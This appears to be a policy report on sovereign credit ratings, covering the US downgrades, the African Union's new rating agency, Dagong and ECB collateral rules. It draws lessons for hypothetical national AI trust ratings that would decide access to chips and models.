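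There is less evidence that governments tell credit agencies what grades to give their allies, but almost all of it concerns private agencies. All nine agencies that Fuchs and Gehring studied were privately owned during the study period. Dähler notes that a Chinese state-owned company later took over Dagong, in April 2019. Comparing Dagong's grades before and after the takeover, with other agencies' grades for the same countries as a control, would be one of the few ways to see how state ownership affects a rater. Dähler did not plan such a test. There may be more cases to study as publicly owned rivals are founded.

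A government that graded other countries itself might not need to bend its ratings to favour its friends, because it could make friendship one of the criteria. The Diffusion Rule's test for partner countries included friendship with the United States. The weak effect of alliances on Moody's or Fitch ratings is therefore no reason to expect neutral grades from the US Commerce Department or its counterpart in Beijing.

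Even a private AI rater's bias would be hard to detect. Economists found the credit agencies' home advantage by comparing nine agencies over 23 years, and the strictest test works only where several of them rated the same country. With a single AI rater, there would be no other ratings to compare, and any favour to its home country would look the same as a judgement that the country was safe.

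## Disputes: what governments have done about ratings they rejected

Governments that object to a rating usually act before economists have settled whether it is biased. The United States, the African Union and China have all tried to weaken ratings they disliked. Their success depended more on who needed their bonds than on the quality of their complaints.

### The $2 trillion

On 5 August 2011 S&P cut the United States from AAA to AA+, the first time one of the big three had taken away the country's top grade. Congress had just ended a standoff over the legal limit on federal borrowing by passing the Budget Control Act. S&P had looked for about $4 trillion of savings over ten years, and the act provided a little over $2 trillion.

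S&P showed the Treasury its reasoning that afternoon, and officials found a flaw. The Congressional Budget Office had measured the act's savings against a forecast in which the spending Congress approves each year grows with inflation. S&P had subtracted the same savings from a forecast in which that spending grows faster, in line with the economy. The mismatch made S&P's projection of the debt in 2021 about $2 trillion too high, at 93% of GDP instead of 85%.

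S&P corrected the figures but still published the downgrade that evening. The Treasury's reply, reprinted as ENEWSPF's *Just the Facts* (2011), accuses S&P of replacing its economic reason with a political one after the economic one had failed. John Bellows (2011), the Treasury official who wrote the reply, argued that millions of investors judged American credit every minute and had reached the opposite view.

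John Chambers, who ran S&P's sovereign ratings, conceded the point about the forecast but said the rating depended as much on debt in five years as on debt in ten, according to the Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*. The correction lowered the five-year debt projection only slightly, from 81% of GDP to 79%. In Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011), the economist John Taylor denied that S&P had made a mathematical error, since S&P and the Treasury had chosen different assumptions about future spending.

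Taylor is right that there was no arithmetic error, but the combination S&P used was inconsistent, and S&P dropped it within hours. It is harder to say whether the grade should have changed too. S&P's method allows for political judgement, and Congress had come close to stopping payments. But the committee had reached its view using the wrong debt path, and outsiders cannot know how it would have voted with the right one.

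The same day, the Federal Reserve (2011) and three other regulators announced that banks would need no more capital against Treasury bonds than before. This required no exemption, because American rules at the time gave Treasury bonds a risk weight of zero regardless of their rating. The international standard also gives a zero weight to every government rated AA- or better.

### The fraud suit

According to DS News, the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013, alleging that it had misrepresented the risk of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. S&P said the government was punishing it for downgrading US debt.

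S&P had some grounds for suspicion. ThinkAdvisor (2015) notes that it was the only rater the department sued. The chairman of its parent company also swore that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner called him three days after the downgrade and warned that the government would look at S&P's conduct very carefully. Geithner's spokeswoman denied it.

The evidence against retaliation is stronger. Attorney General Eric Holder dated the start of the investigation to November 2009, 21 months before the downgrade. S&P's lawyers obtained some 290 million documents from the government, and Stuart Delery, a senior Justice Department official, said S&P had acknowledged finding nothing in them to support its claim. In January 2017 Moody's, which had left the United States at Aaa, paid about $864 million to settle similar allegations.

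S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half of it for the federal government and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. As part of the deal, the Department of Justice required S&P to formally retract its claim of retaliation. A retraction that a company signs to end a lawsuit proves little by itself, so the search that found no evidence of retaliation matters more. S&P admitted to a statement of facts but not to breaking any law, and the radio reporter Jim Zarroli quoted critics who thought the settlement was too lenient. The federal share was less than a seventh of what the department had asked for, which also makes retaliation seem less likely.

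### Fitch, Moody's and the bond market

Fitch cut the United States to AA+ on 1 August 2023, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called the decision arbitrary and based on outdated data. Moody's cut the country to Aa1 on 16 May 2025, and Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, called Moody's a lagging indicator, which is roughly what the studies comparing ratings with credit default swaps had found.

| Downgrade | 10-year Treasury yield that day | Three trading days later | Other news |
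|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, August 2011 | 2.6% | 2.2% | Euro area crisis; the Federal Reserve promised low rates until mid-2013 |
| Fitch, August 2023 | 4.05% | 4.05%, after reaching 4.2% | The Treasury had just announced heavier borrowing |
| Moody's, May 2025 | 4.4% | 4.6% | Congress was debating a costly tax bill |

Other news at the time makes it impossible to isolate the effect of each downgrade, but US borrowing costs fell just after S&P's cut, which surprised people most. Investors frightened by Europe and falling share prices bought the downgraded bonds because nothing else was as easy to sell in such quantities. By contrast, borrowing costs for the four euro countries in Url's study rose by about 0.2 percentage points within a month of a one-notch cut. The American case is a mild test because the country only moved from the highest grade to the second highest, and nobody has seen how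 a drop to BB would affect it.

### Africa's complaint

African governments cannot count on investors to buy more of their bonds after a downgrade. The 55-member African Union has therefore worked for nearly a decade on a rating agency of its own. *An Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA)* makes the case for it in a brief from the African Peer Review Mechanism, the Union body that reviews how member states are governed. The brief adds to the familiar complaints about distant analysts and hasty downgrades, arguing that the big three are also slow to upgrade African countries and that they reward austerity.

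The most telling complaint concerns the pandemic, when the world's main lending governments offered poor countries a pause in debt payments. According to World Bank records, 48 of the 73 eligible countries took part, including most of those in Africa, but the brief says that fear of a downgrade kept many African governments out. It also says that agencies downgraded Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Senegal for taking part. An agency can reasonably worry about bondholders when a government asks other creditors for relief, but any government that stayed out to protect its rating gave up relief it was entitled to.

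The complaint about cost is shakier. In 2023 the United Nations Development Programme estimated that subjective ratings had cost African countries $74.5 billion in excess interest and lost loans, as Grenada Chronicle's *Can Africa's new credit rating agency change how the continent is assessed?* (2026) reports. UNECA's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026) quotes a United Nations official who later gave a similar number, about $75 billion, as the yearly cost in excess interest alone. That is hard to believe, because it would equal 46% of the continent's entire external debt service in 2024, which the African Union puts at $163 billion, including repayments.

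Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn't a good idea* (2025) also objects to the original estimate, because it compares the agencies' grades with scores that the study's authors did not claim were the best measure of default risk. Chatham House accepts that African governments pay more than others with the same grade, a gap that better grades would not close. It cites International Monetary Fund research in which the gap disappears after allowing for opaque budgets, untaxed informal business and weak regulation.

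Moody's says African governments default about as often as others with the same rating. The regression studies found mixed evidence of bias, and the African Union acted without waiting for better evidence.

### An agency without ratings, so far

The Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) opened in Mauritius on 7 October 2026. Its first sovereign ratings are due by the end of March 2027, and its interim chief executive, Sifiso Falala, says it is talking to 15 governments. It plans research in countries including Mauritius, Kenya, Togo, the Seychelles and Burundi.

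The founders changed their minds about ownership. Under the Mechanism's brief, African governments were to be shareholders, directly or through public institutions. Governments now cannot own shares, according to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026). Private investors are to replace them, but IntelliNews' *Africa Credit Rating Agency created to overcome perceived bias against continent launches* (2026) reports that the Mechanism was still vetting possible partners in May.

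Barring governments from owning shares in AfCRA removes only one kind of influence. Its money will come from shareholders' capital and from rating fees, which issuers will pay under the model the brief chose. A new agency that starts by rating governments will depend on their fees far more than S&P does. Falala also founded Sovereign Africa Ratings, a South African firm that has already rated Ghana, Uganda and South Africa, according to allAfrica's *African Union Names Sifiso Falala Interim CEO of Credit Rating Agency* (2026). His firm counts natural resources as a separate strength, which would help many African borrowers if AfCRA did the same. Testing whether this method predicts default better will require data on actual defaults.

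Falala says he wants more accurate ratings rather than higher ones. Analysts quoted in eNCA's *Africa launches own credit agency in bid for cheaper borrowing* (2026) propose judging AfCRA by whether it ever downgrades an African government. That is a fair test of courage, though an agency could pass it by downgrading one country that everybody already distrusts.

Investors may not use even an honest agency's ratings, because a fund manager choosing between Congolese and Philippine bonds needs one scale that covers both. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?* cites the precedent of Scope, a German agency that began issuing ratings in 2012 as a European alternative to the big three. Scope's share of the world market is still below 1%, and it has not made borrowing cheaper for Europeans.

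AfCRA's supporters have a better argument about lenders inside Africa. Misheck Mutize, who has spoken for the project, estimates in allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Agency* (2026) that African pension funds, banks and other investors hold about $4 trillion, much of it in short-term government paper. Africa had fewer than 4,000 ratings at the end of 2025, against 823,000 in the European Union. These investors can use a scale that compares African borrowers with one another. Twenty-three African countries have no rating from the big three, and a first opinion is more useful for them than a fourth would be for Kenya. Chatham House opposes the agency but agrees that it could be useful for debt in local currencies.

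Some African institutions have responded in other ways. The Standard's *GCR affirms Afreximbank ratings, removes rating watch on reduced sovereign risk* reports that Afreximbank, a trade bank with many African governments among its shareholders, ended its relationship with Fitch in January 2026, saying that Fitch no longer understood its mission. Fitch also cut it to speculative grade. Afreximbank kept a good rating from GCR, the largest rating agency based in Africa, which is majority-owned by Moody's. allAfrica's *AfDB Launches Initiative to Strengthen Africa's Sovereign Credit Rating Capacity* (2026) describes a programme that the African Development Bank began in November 2026 to train governments in dealing with the agencies. Training is the least dramatic response and perhaps the most useful, since the big three will go on setting the grades that foreign lenders read.

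### Dagong

China was the first to have a rival rater, Dagong, a private firm founded in 1994. Dagong published its first sovereign ratings in July 2010 and placed the United States below China. It then cut the American grade four times, to BBB+ in January 2018, three notches above speculative grade. Dagong and the American agencies disagreed partly about what a default is. Dagong held that a government that prints money to pay its debts is cheating its creditors, whereas the American agencies count a bond as repaid if the dollars arrive on time.

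The United States mostly ignored Dagong. In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to register it, saying Dagong could not comply with American rules on records and inspections, so American regulations could not use its ratings. Chinese officials did not act on the ratings either. China still held more than $1 trillion of US government debt when Dagong rated that debt BBB+.

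On 17 August 2018 two Chinese regulators suspended Dagong from much of its bond rating business for a year. Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Credit Rating Firm Hit by Business Ban* (2018) called this the harshest punishment yet for a major rating firm. Dagong had sold consulting services to companies it rated, charged them high fees, and given the investigators false information. The regulators also found its management "chaotic", according to DW's *China suspends Dagong ratings agency* (2018). None of the charges concerned its ratings of governments. In April 2019 a state-controlled company, China Reform Holdings, took 58% of Dagong, according to Caixin Global's *State Firm Takes Over Disgraced Credit Rating Agency Dagong* (2019). Dagong returned to the market that November.

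The African Union's brief cites Dagong as an encouraging example without mentioning the suspension. Dagong showed that a rater outside the West can win attention, but it never found foreign lenders who would act on its ratings.

Chinese ratings matter to borrowers who want Chinese money, and foreign firms now issue them too. Zawya reports that the Africa Finance Corporation, an infrastructure lender, has an A on S&P's global scale and a AAA from S&P's Chinese subsidiary on a scale made for the Chinese market. The grades do not contradict each other, because the Chinese scale ranks borrowers for investors in China, but each grade is useful only to investors who use its scale.

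### Who could use which response

| Response | Example | Result | Open to a weak country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that home rules still treat the debt as safe | US regulators, 2011 | Banks had no reason to sell | Only for its own banks, not for foreign lenders |
| Go to court | US mortgage suit, 2013; an Italian trial over sovereign downgrades | $1.375 billion from S&P; acquittals in Italy | In its own courts, with little hold over a foreign firm |
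| Ignore the rating | The United States and Dagong | No visible cost | Only if lenders ignore it too |
| Found a rival | The African Union | No sovereign ratings yet | Yes |
| End the contract | Afreximbank and Fitch | Fitch still downgraded the bank | Yes, though the agency can go on rating it |
| Change policy to avoid a downgrade | African governments that refused debt relief | Less relief | Yes |

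The American suit in the row on lawsuits did not challenge the sovereign rating. Italian prosecutors did challenge one, accusing S&P and Fitch staff of manipulating markets with downgrades of Italy during the euro crisis. A court acquitted the staff in 2017.

Weak countries can therefore use several of these responses, but the easiest and most effective ones depend on a government's position. The American regulators could reassure banks because they wrote the rules banks follow, and the Treasury could ignore Dagong's ratings because buyers of its bonds ignored them too.

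### What a low AI trust rating would leave a country able to do

Controlling the supply of chips and models is the AI equivalent of issuing the bond that everybody wants. Suppose a respected rater gave the United States a poor grade for handling frontier AI. American companies would keep their access to chips and models, since no foreign government could take it away, and Washington could leave the grade out of its own rules. This is the safest prediction from these disputes because it doesn't depend on whether the grade is fair. Russia and other large states with little supply of their own would be in a weaker position than the United States.

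A buying country could not exempt itself from a rule that refused it chips, because the rule would be in another country's law. It could object, as Singapore did within a day of the November 2026 licence rule, but that rule still took effect. Even the US Treasury, which had a sound objection and the staff to find it in an afternoon, got S&P to change a number but not the grade. A small state would probably do no better by arguing, but it might by bargaining if it had something the supplier wanted, as the United Arab Emirates' move to a better export group suggests.

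A government could also turn to another supplier, but this would be easier for models, which it can download, than for advanced chips, which only a few factories make.

A rival rater would help a country only to the extent that suppliers acted on its grades. If the companies that sell 95% of advanced chips use one rater and the rest use another, a pass from the second gives a country access to at most 5% of the market. African pension funds might use AfCRA's ratings, but a regional AI rater would have no comparable users unless its region made chips or strong models. A rival is more likely to serve a competing supplier, so that a country could fail on the American scale and pass on a Chinese one, much as the Africa Finance Corporation has a grade for each market. Countries near the cutoff could then choose between suppliers, and both suppliers would be tempted to lower their requirements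 to win them.

An AI rater would also be subject to the law of some government it rates. The evidence does not show that Washington punished S&P for the downgrade, and Dagong's offences seem to have been real. But S&P could afford two years of litigation to find out whether its suspicion of retaliation was justified. A rater with thirty staff could not afford that if it were investigated soon after marking down its own government, and it might rate that government more leniently next time.

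## Rules tied to ratings: their measured effects and the attempts to remove them

American regulators could reassure banks after the 2011 downgrade because they wrote the rules on Treasury bonds. Most governments also borrow from investors who follow rules written abroad, and many of those rules set a minimum rating. Since 2010, regulators in the largest economies have tried to remove ratings from their rules, with limited success. Economists have found a good way to measure the effects on a company or bank when its rating falls because of another borrower's debts.

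### How ratings entered the rules

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the minimum capital that banks must hold at 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models. Under the standardised approach, which nearly all banks in emerging markets used in 2014, the weight on a government's bonds depends on the government's credit rating.

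| Government's rating | Risk weight | Capital needed for $1,000 million of its bonds |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 0% | $0 |
| A+ to A- | 20% | $16 million |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 50% | $40 million |
| BB+ to B- | 100% | $80 million |
| Below B- | 150% | $120 million |
| Unrated | 100% | $80 million |

Suppose a bank holds $1,000 million of bonds from a government rated A-. The 20% weight gives $200 million of risk-weighted assets, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of that, or $16 million. If the rating falls one notch to BBB+, the weight rises to 50% and the bank needs $40 million. It can raise another $24 million of capital or sell $600 million of the bonds, since $16 million is enough for only $400 million of them. For the full holding, two more notches, down to BBB-, would not change the requirement, but the next one, to BB+, would double it to $80 million.

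Supervisors may allow banks a lower risk weight on their own government's debt in its own currency. Lengwiler and Orphanides (2023) point out in *Collateral Framework* that European law gave a zero weight to the euro debt of every euro area government. The jumps in risk weight therefore matter mainly when banks hold foreign governments' bonds.

Investment funds have similar limits. A pension fund's guidelines may forbid it to hold anything below BBB-. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation, cites a survey in which every pension fund used ratings and over 90% had formal guidelines directing their use (FSB 2014). When a government loses investment grade, these investors may have to sell its bonds at the same time, and *Credit Ratings, the Financial System and Monetary Policy* warns of significant selling pressure at that point.

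Contracts can also contain rating triggers. In Manso's model, the interest on a loan rises as the borrower's rating falls. Some other contracts let the other party demand more collateral after a downgrade, and some force the borrower to buy back its bonds. The borrower then has to find cash just when raising it has become harder.

Central banks use ratings when they lend to commercial banks. The borrowing bank pledges bonds as collateral, and the central bank lends a little less than the bonds are worth. The difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 7%, bonds worth 100 secure a loan of 93. If the central bank refuses a bond, the haircut is in effect 100%, and banks have less reason to own the bond.

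### Companies under their government's ceiling

The effect of a downgrade is hard to measure because the borrower's troubles usually cause both the downgrade and whatever follows. In *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017) got around this by using the sovereign ceiling, the agencies' long-standing practice of rarely rating a company above its home country's government.

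If a government's rating falls from A to A-, an exporter rated A will probably be downgraded too, even if its own business has not changed. A weaker company in the same country, rated BBB+, is below the ceiling and can keep its rating. Both companies face the same recession and tax rises. If the stronger one then cuts its investment more, the country's troubles are a poor explanation, since they should hurt the weaker company at least as much.

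Almeida and colleagues studied non-financial companies in 80 countries between 1990 and 2013. They found 73 cases in which a company was rated at or above its government when the government was downgraded. They matched each of these companies with others in the same country and year that were rated below the government and were similar in size, debt, cash, foreign sales, government ownership and dependence on government spending.

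Companies at the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7% in the year of the downgrade. The comparison group cut its investment by 2.6 percentage points, a difference of about 6.4 points, or 8.9 after a statistical correction for imperfect matches. At 6.4 points, a company with $1,000 million of capital would invest $64 million less in plant and equipment that year.

Gillum's *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (2017), a digest of the study for investment analysts, also reports borrowing costs. Yields on the bonds of companies at the ceiling rose by 0.34 percentage points more than those of the comparison group within three months, and 0.61 points more within six. The two groups behaved alike when a government got into fiscal trouble but kept its rating, which suggests that strong companies do not simply suffer more whenever their government is in difficulty.

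Companies at the ceiling cut their net new debt from 7.5% of assets to 2.4%, a fall of 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 points at other companies. Almeida and colleagues consider this result less solid than the one on investment.

### Banks at the ceiling

Adelino and Ferreira used the same idea for banks. *Bank Ratings and Lending Supply*, their 2014 working paper, gives the fullest account of the tests. It covers loans made jointly by groups of banks from 1982 to 2012, with 480 lenders and about 60,000 borrowers. In 110 cases, involving 53 banks, a bank was at the ceiling when its government was downgraded. Many of these cases were in Argentina, Egypt, Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain. The table gives the change at these banks minus the change at otherwise similar banks below the ceiling.

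| Outcome after the government's downgrade | Extra change for banks at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Credit rating | 1.4 to 1.5 notches lower (1.0 to 1.2 after allowing for fixed differences between banks) |
| Number of loans | About 30% fewer |
| Interest margin on loans | 0.17 to 0.45 percentage points higher |
| Long-term and interbank funding | Lower by 3 to 5 points of total funding |
| Cost of insuring the bank's debt against default | 0.45 to 0.65 percentage points higher |

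Local companies might also have wanted fewer loans, so Adelino and Ferreira repeated the tests with foreign borrowers only and found similar results. If a Spanish bank lends less to a Brazilian company after Spain's downgrade, a slump in Spain is unlikely to be why the company borrowed less. Loans from both groups of banks had grown at about the same rate before the downgrades, and the groups' lending did not diverge in banking crises without a downgrade. *Bank ratings and lending supply* (Adelino and Ferreira, 2016), the published version, reaches the same conclusion.

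These studies are better causal evidence than the histories of East Asia and the euro area, which don't show what would have happened to the same country without its downgrade. In these studies, a company or bank in the same country rated a few notches lower serves as a rough comparison.

The ceiling does have some basis, though, because a government in trouble may tax its strongest companies, stop them from sending money abroad, or be unable to rescue its banks. A bank rated on the assumption of a state rescue is riskier once the state is weaker. Adelino and Ferreira control for the value of government support and for banks' holdings of government bonds, which answers much of this objection but probably not all of it.

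The gap between the groups may also exaggerate the loss to the economy. If a bank at the ceiling drops 30 loans and a rival below it picks up 10 of them, the measured gap is 40 loans, but borrowers have lost only 20.

Neither study proves that rules cause the damage. Investors may sell because a rule requires it, because they expect others to sell, or because they trust the agency. Almeida and colleagues found larger effects for the kind of downgrade that raises banks' capital requirements, which suggests that rules matter, but they caution that 73 companies are too few to divide into groups reliably. There is strong evidence that ratings affect investment and lending, but only suggestive evidence that regulation is the main reason.

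### The European Central Bank's minimum rating

Almost every central bank accepts its own government's bonds as collateral without conditions. When the euro began, the European Central Bank (ECB) did the same for the bonds of euro-area governments. In 2005, after governments had loosened the limits on their budget deficits, it introduced a minimum rating, initially in the A range. The ECB reasoned that careless governments had paid more to borrow when they had separate currencies, and that the euro had weakened this discipline. Otmar Issing, a member of its Executive Board, warned that year that using collateral rules to police budgets would "politicise the ECB's operations" and threaten its independence.

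The ECB lowered the minimum rating to BBB- during the financial crisis as a temporary measure. It planned to restore the old minimum, but GlobalCapital's *ECB’s U-turn on Eurosystem ratings gives Greece reprieve* reports that the ECB gave up the plan when Greek bonds were in danger of failing to meet it.

*Is the ECB collateral framework compromising the safe-asset status* (2018), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, shows how the ECB ties collateral haircuts to credit ratings. The ECB takes the best of the ratings from Moody's, Fitch, S&P and the Canadian agency DBRS, and places the government on one of three steps. In 2018 the haircut on a one-year government bond was 1% at A- and 7% at BBB+, one notch lower. Italy fell below A- in February 2017. The Bank of England, which sets haircuts by its own criteria, kept its haircut on Italian bonds stable.

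Lengwiler and Orphanides work out what such steps do to a government's borrowing costs. In their model banks accept a lower return on government bonds than on ordinary loans because bonds are easier to pledge. The bond's yield is

r = R − (1 − h) × ξ

where R is the return on loans, h is the haircut, and ξ is the cost of pledging a loan instead of a bond. Take invented figures of 5% for R and 2% for ξ, with the ECB's actual haircuts in 2019 on bonds of five to seven years. The haircut was 2% for a government rated A, so its bonds would yield 3.04%. At BBB the haircut was 10% and the yield would be 3.20%. At BB the ECB refused the bond, which makes h equal to 100% and the yield 5%. The first downgrade costs the government 0.16 percentage points and the second costs it 1.8.

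A government with debts equal to its GDP would eventually pay an extra 1.8% of GDP in interest each year. That adds to its debt and helps keep its rating low. The model therefore has two stable outcomes for the same government, as Calvo's does. In one, its bonds are eligible and its debt is low. In the other, which here results from a central bank's rule, its bonds are ineligible and its debt is high.

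The pandemic provided a partial test of the effect of rules tied to ratings. Italy's spread over Germany widened by more than one percentage point within days in early March 2020. The ECB began an emergency programme of bond purchases, but spreads narrowed only briefly. On 22 April it announced that it would ignore downgrades, and spreads then fell sharply even though public finances were worsening. In March 2022 it announced that it would gradually return to ratings by 2024, and spreads widened again.

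Lengwiler and Orphanides acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effects of the collateral rule from those of the ECB's other decisions. In 2022 the ECB was also preparing to raise interest rates for the first time in over a decade, which would have worried holders of Italian debt anyway. But the spread on two-year bonds reacted later than the others, which supports their explanation because those bonds would mature before the rating rule came back.

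Schuster (2023) finds in *Sovereign Spreads, Central Bank Collateral Frameworks, and Periphery Premia in the Eurozone* that differences between euro governments' yields first emerged in response to the 2005 rule. But according to Bruegel, all euro government bonds of the same maturity got the same haircut until the crisis. If Schuster is right, investors were demanding different yields because of a rule that had not yet treated any government differently.

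Orphanides, in *ECB Monetary Policy and Euro Area Governance*, goes further and traces the instability of the bond markets to the 2005 decision. He sat on the ECB's Governing Council as Cyprus's central bank governor until 2012, so this is partly an insider's view. He attributes a great deal to one rule, though. Greece had hidden its deficit and Irish banks had failed, so investors would have had reason to sell under any collateral rule.

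### Waiving the rule for Greece

On 3 May 2010, days after S&P cut Greece to speculative grade, the ECB announced that its minimum rating would no longer apply to Greek government bonds. The bonds still met the minimum, because the ECB counted the best rating and Moody's still had Greece at A3. The ECB's Governing Council, which made the decision, consists of the ECB's board and the heads of the national central banks.

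The ECB's *Decision of the European Central Bank of 6 May 2010* (2010) sets out the Council's legal power to change its criteria at any time and to judge a borrower's credit on any information it considers relevant. The Council had reviewed the rescue programme that Greece had just negotiated, found it appropriate, and concluded that the bonds were good enough "irrespective of any external credit assessment". The ECB could therefore always have made its own judgement, but for five years it relied on the agencies, until it could no longer accept their ratings.

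The ECB later announced that it was withdrawing the waiver in 2015 (*Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations*), restoring it in 2016 (ECB, 2016) and ending it again in 2018 (Proto Thema, *ECB President Mario Draghi announces the end waiver for Greek bonds*). In 2020 it eased its collateral rules and again accepted junk-rated Greek debt (Proto Thema, *ECB eases collateral rules, accepts junk-rated Greek debt*).

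| Date | Treatment of Greek government bonds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Minimum rating suspended | Greece had agreed a rescue programme |
| February 2015 | Minimum applied again | The ECB could not assume that the programme review would succeed |
| June 2016 | Suspended again, with special haircuts | Greece was committed to its programme |
| August 2018 | Minimum applied again | The programme expired |
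| April 2020 | Suspended again | Pandemic |

Until the pandemic, each decision followed Greece's standing with its official lenders rather than a change in its rating. The withdrawal in 2015 came ten days after Greek voters elected a government that wanted to renegotiate the programme. Greek banks could still get emergency loans through their own central bank, so the ECB did not cut them off entirely. But Bruegel cites the withdrawal as a decision that risked making the ECB look political, as Issing had feared. A rating threshold was supposed to spare the ECB such choices, but the ECB still made them in the most contested case, during a negotiation.

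The ECB's reason for waiving the rule seems to apply beyond Greece, although the ECB is only one institution and Greece was the worst case in its history. Enforcing the rule against Greece in 2010 would have hurt the banks that held Greek bonds, including many outside Greece, and the ECB was responsible for those banks too.

### Portugal and its one good rating

The ECB also gave Portugal a waiver in July 2011, the month Moody's cut the country to speculative grade, again citing an approved economic programme (ECB, 2011). After Portugal completed the programme in 2014, it no longer had a basis for a waiver, and its bonds qualified only because one of the four agencies still rated them investment grade.

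That agency was DBRS, the smallest of the four. According to Fox Business' *Portugal keeps bond rating that ensures continuing ECB help*, it was the only major agency that had not cut Portugal to speculative grade after the country's €78 billion bailout. Its rating, BBB (low), was the lowest investment grade and determined whether the ECB could keep buying Portuguese bonds under its stimulus programme. Euromoney's *Rating review puts Portugal on edge* reports that speculation before DBRS's review on 21 October 2016 made Portuguese bonds more volatile. DBRS kept the rating unchanged.

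Manso's model shows that only the generous outcome is possible under a rule that uses the highest rating, and Portugal's experience fits. Under a rule that used the lowest or average rating, Portugal would have lost its eligibility years earlier. But the lenient rule also made Portugal dependent on one committee in Toronto, so that eventually a downgrade by the agency that rated it highest would have hurt it most.

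### Taking ratings out of the rules

The FSB published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) five months after the first Greek waiver ("CRA" stands for credit rating agency). It used the term "hard-wiring" for the problem of rating thresholds in laws and contracts that make many investors act at once. It asked regulators to remove or replace references to ratings wherever possible, but only once a safe alternative exists. Under the principles, central banks should form their own view of the bonds they accept, and banks should assess their own risks, with more expected of large ones. Nobody should use a downgrade as an automatic trigger for large demands for collateral.

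The principles do not call for anyone to stop reading ratings. Ravi Menon, then head of Singapore's central bank, oversaw the 2014 review. He said in the FSB's announcement that the objective was "not to eradicate" ratings but to promote sound judgement.

The United States went furthest in removing ratings from its rules. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, requires federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards. For banks' lending to foreign governments, regulators replaced ratings with the OECD's country risk classifications, which export credit agencies use to price their guarantees. The Securities and Exchange Commission allowed securities firms lighter treatment of bonds that the firms themselves judge to have minimal credit risk, using evidence such as spreads and default statistics.

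The OECD scale runs from 0 to 7, and the American capital rules attach weights of 0%, 20%, 50%, 100% and 150% to bands of it, so requirements still change in steps. The regulators replaced one outside grade with another that is coarser and that fewer people watch. Rich OECD members have no classification and get a zero weight unless they default. A downgrade of Italy therefore no longer changes an American bank's capital requirement, which removes the cliff effect, but a real deterioration in Italy's finances doesn't change it either.

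Section 939A also stops at federal agencies, so it did not touch the state regulators' use of ratings in insurers' capital rules.

A 2013 European Union regulation required the European Commission to review references to ratings in EU law, with the aim of deleting all those used for regulatory purposes by 1 January 2020 if it had found suitable alternatives. That condition was not met, and EU capital rules still sort many foreign governments' bonds into steps based on their ratings.

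The Basel Committee also kept ratings in its rules. In December 2014 it proposed replacing them with financial ratios in the standardised weights for lending to banks and companies. Banks and others objected that a couple of ratios could not capture a borrower's risk, and a year later the Committee put the ratings back but required banks to do their own checks as well. The weights for governments did not change. For its liquidity rules, which set how many easily sold assets a bank must keep, the Committee had already concluded that market indicators alone were not enough.

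### Why reliance persisted

By May 2014, the FSB's reviewers had found that few countries had proposed any alternative standard to ratings, although investors and banks were supposed to be using such standards by the end of 2015. Almost all central banks still used ratings in some way to decide which assets they would accept.

Every substitute for ratings had drawbacks. Market prices react faster, but the FSB warned that rules based on them could produce the same herding, with every bank selling when the price of default insurance rose. Banks' own models avoid a common trigger, but the Basel Committee found that different banks calculated quite different capital requirements, partly because of differences in their practices rather than in the risks. A bank also gains from rating its own assets generously, since it needs less capital if it does. Small pension funds cannot afford analysts for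 every country they invest in, and ratings are cheap and usually adequate for them. The funds in the survey named the lack of suitable alternatives as the main obstacle.

The review also found much of the reliance on ratings in private contracts, investment mandates and firms' internal limits, which regulators do not directly control. Removing a reference to ratings from a law does not change the contracts that copied it, and a fund manager whose mandate allows only investment-grade bonds needs the client's consent to change the mandate.

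The position in 2026 is much the same. The FSB's web page *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings* lists no key document later than the 2014 review. In February 2025 the ECB announced that it would judge private borrowers' assets offered as collateral by their second-best rating instead of their best, so that one generous agency would no longer be enough. It would still use the best rating for euro area governments (ECB 2025). Bundesbank's *Information on changes to the Eurosystem collateral framework* (2026) describes rules in force from 30 March 2026 that still require a rating equivalent to BBB- for some private assets to be eligible. The ECB has also decided to return to a single list of acceptable collateral and end its temporary framework, although some loans with pandemic-era state guarantees stay eligible until the end of 2026.

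After sixteen years of reform, many central banks have their own analysts, and American bank capital rules no longer mention S&P or Moody's. But large decisions that depended on ratings, such as how the ECB treats a euro government's bonds, mostly still do.

### A country's AI grade outside its first use

A national AI trust rating would start with one purpose, deciding access to chips and models, but others would soon have reasons to use it. Cloud companies must decide which foreign customers to check closely. Insurers have to set premiums for data centres in countries they know little about. Immigration officers already ask which visiting researchers might take sensitive work home. A government with no AI specialists may want export rules that resemble Washington's. A published grade would be free for all of them and would give them an excuse if something went wrong.

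Judging by the history of credit ratings, this kind of spread is likely, but probably only after an important government or supplier has used an AI grade officially. Governments helped create the demand for credit ratings by writing them into banking and investment rules over many decades, and the existing rankings of AI governance have no such backing. After official use, an AI grade could spread fast, because companies tend to be cautious about export rules. Soon after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a law firm was advising developers to consider nationality controls on their users.

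Each new use would fit the grade less well. A low grade for a government that tolerates chip smuggling is useful for judging the risk of selling chips there, but it is of very little use for judging a doctoral student from that country, who may have left because of the government.

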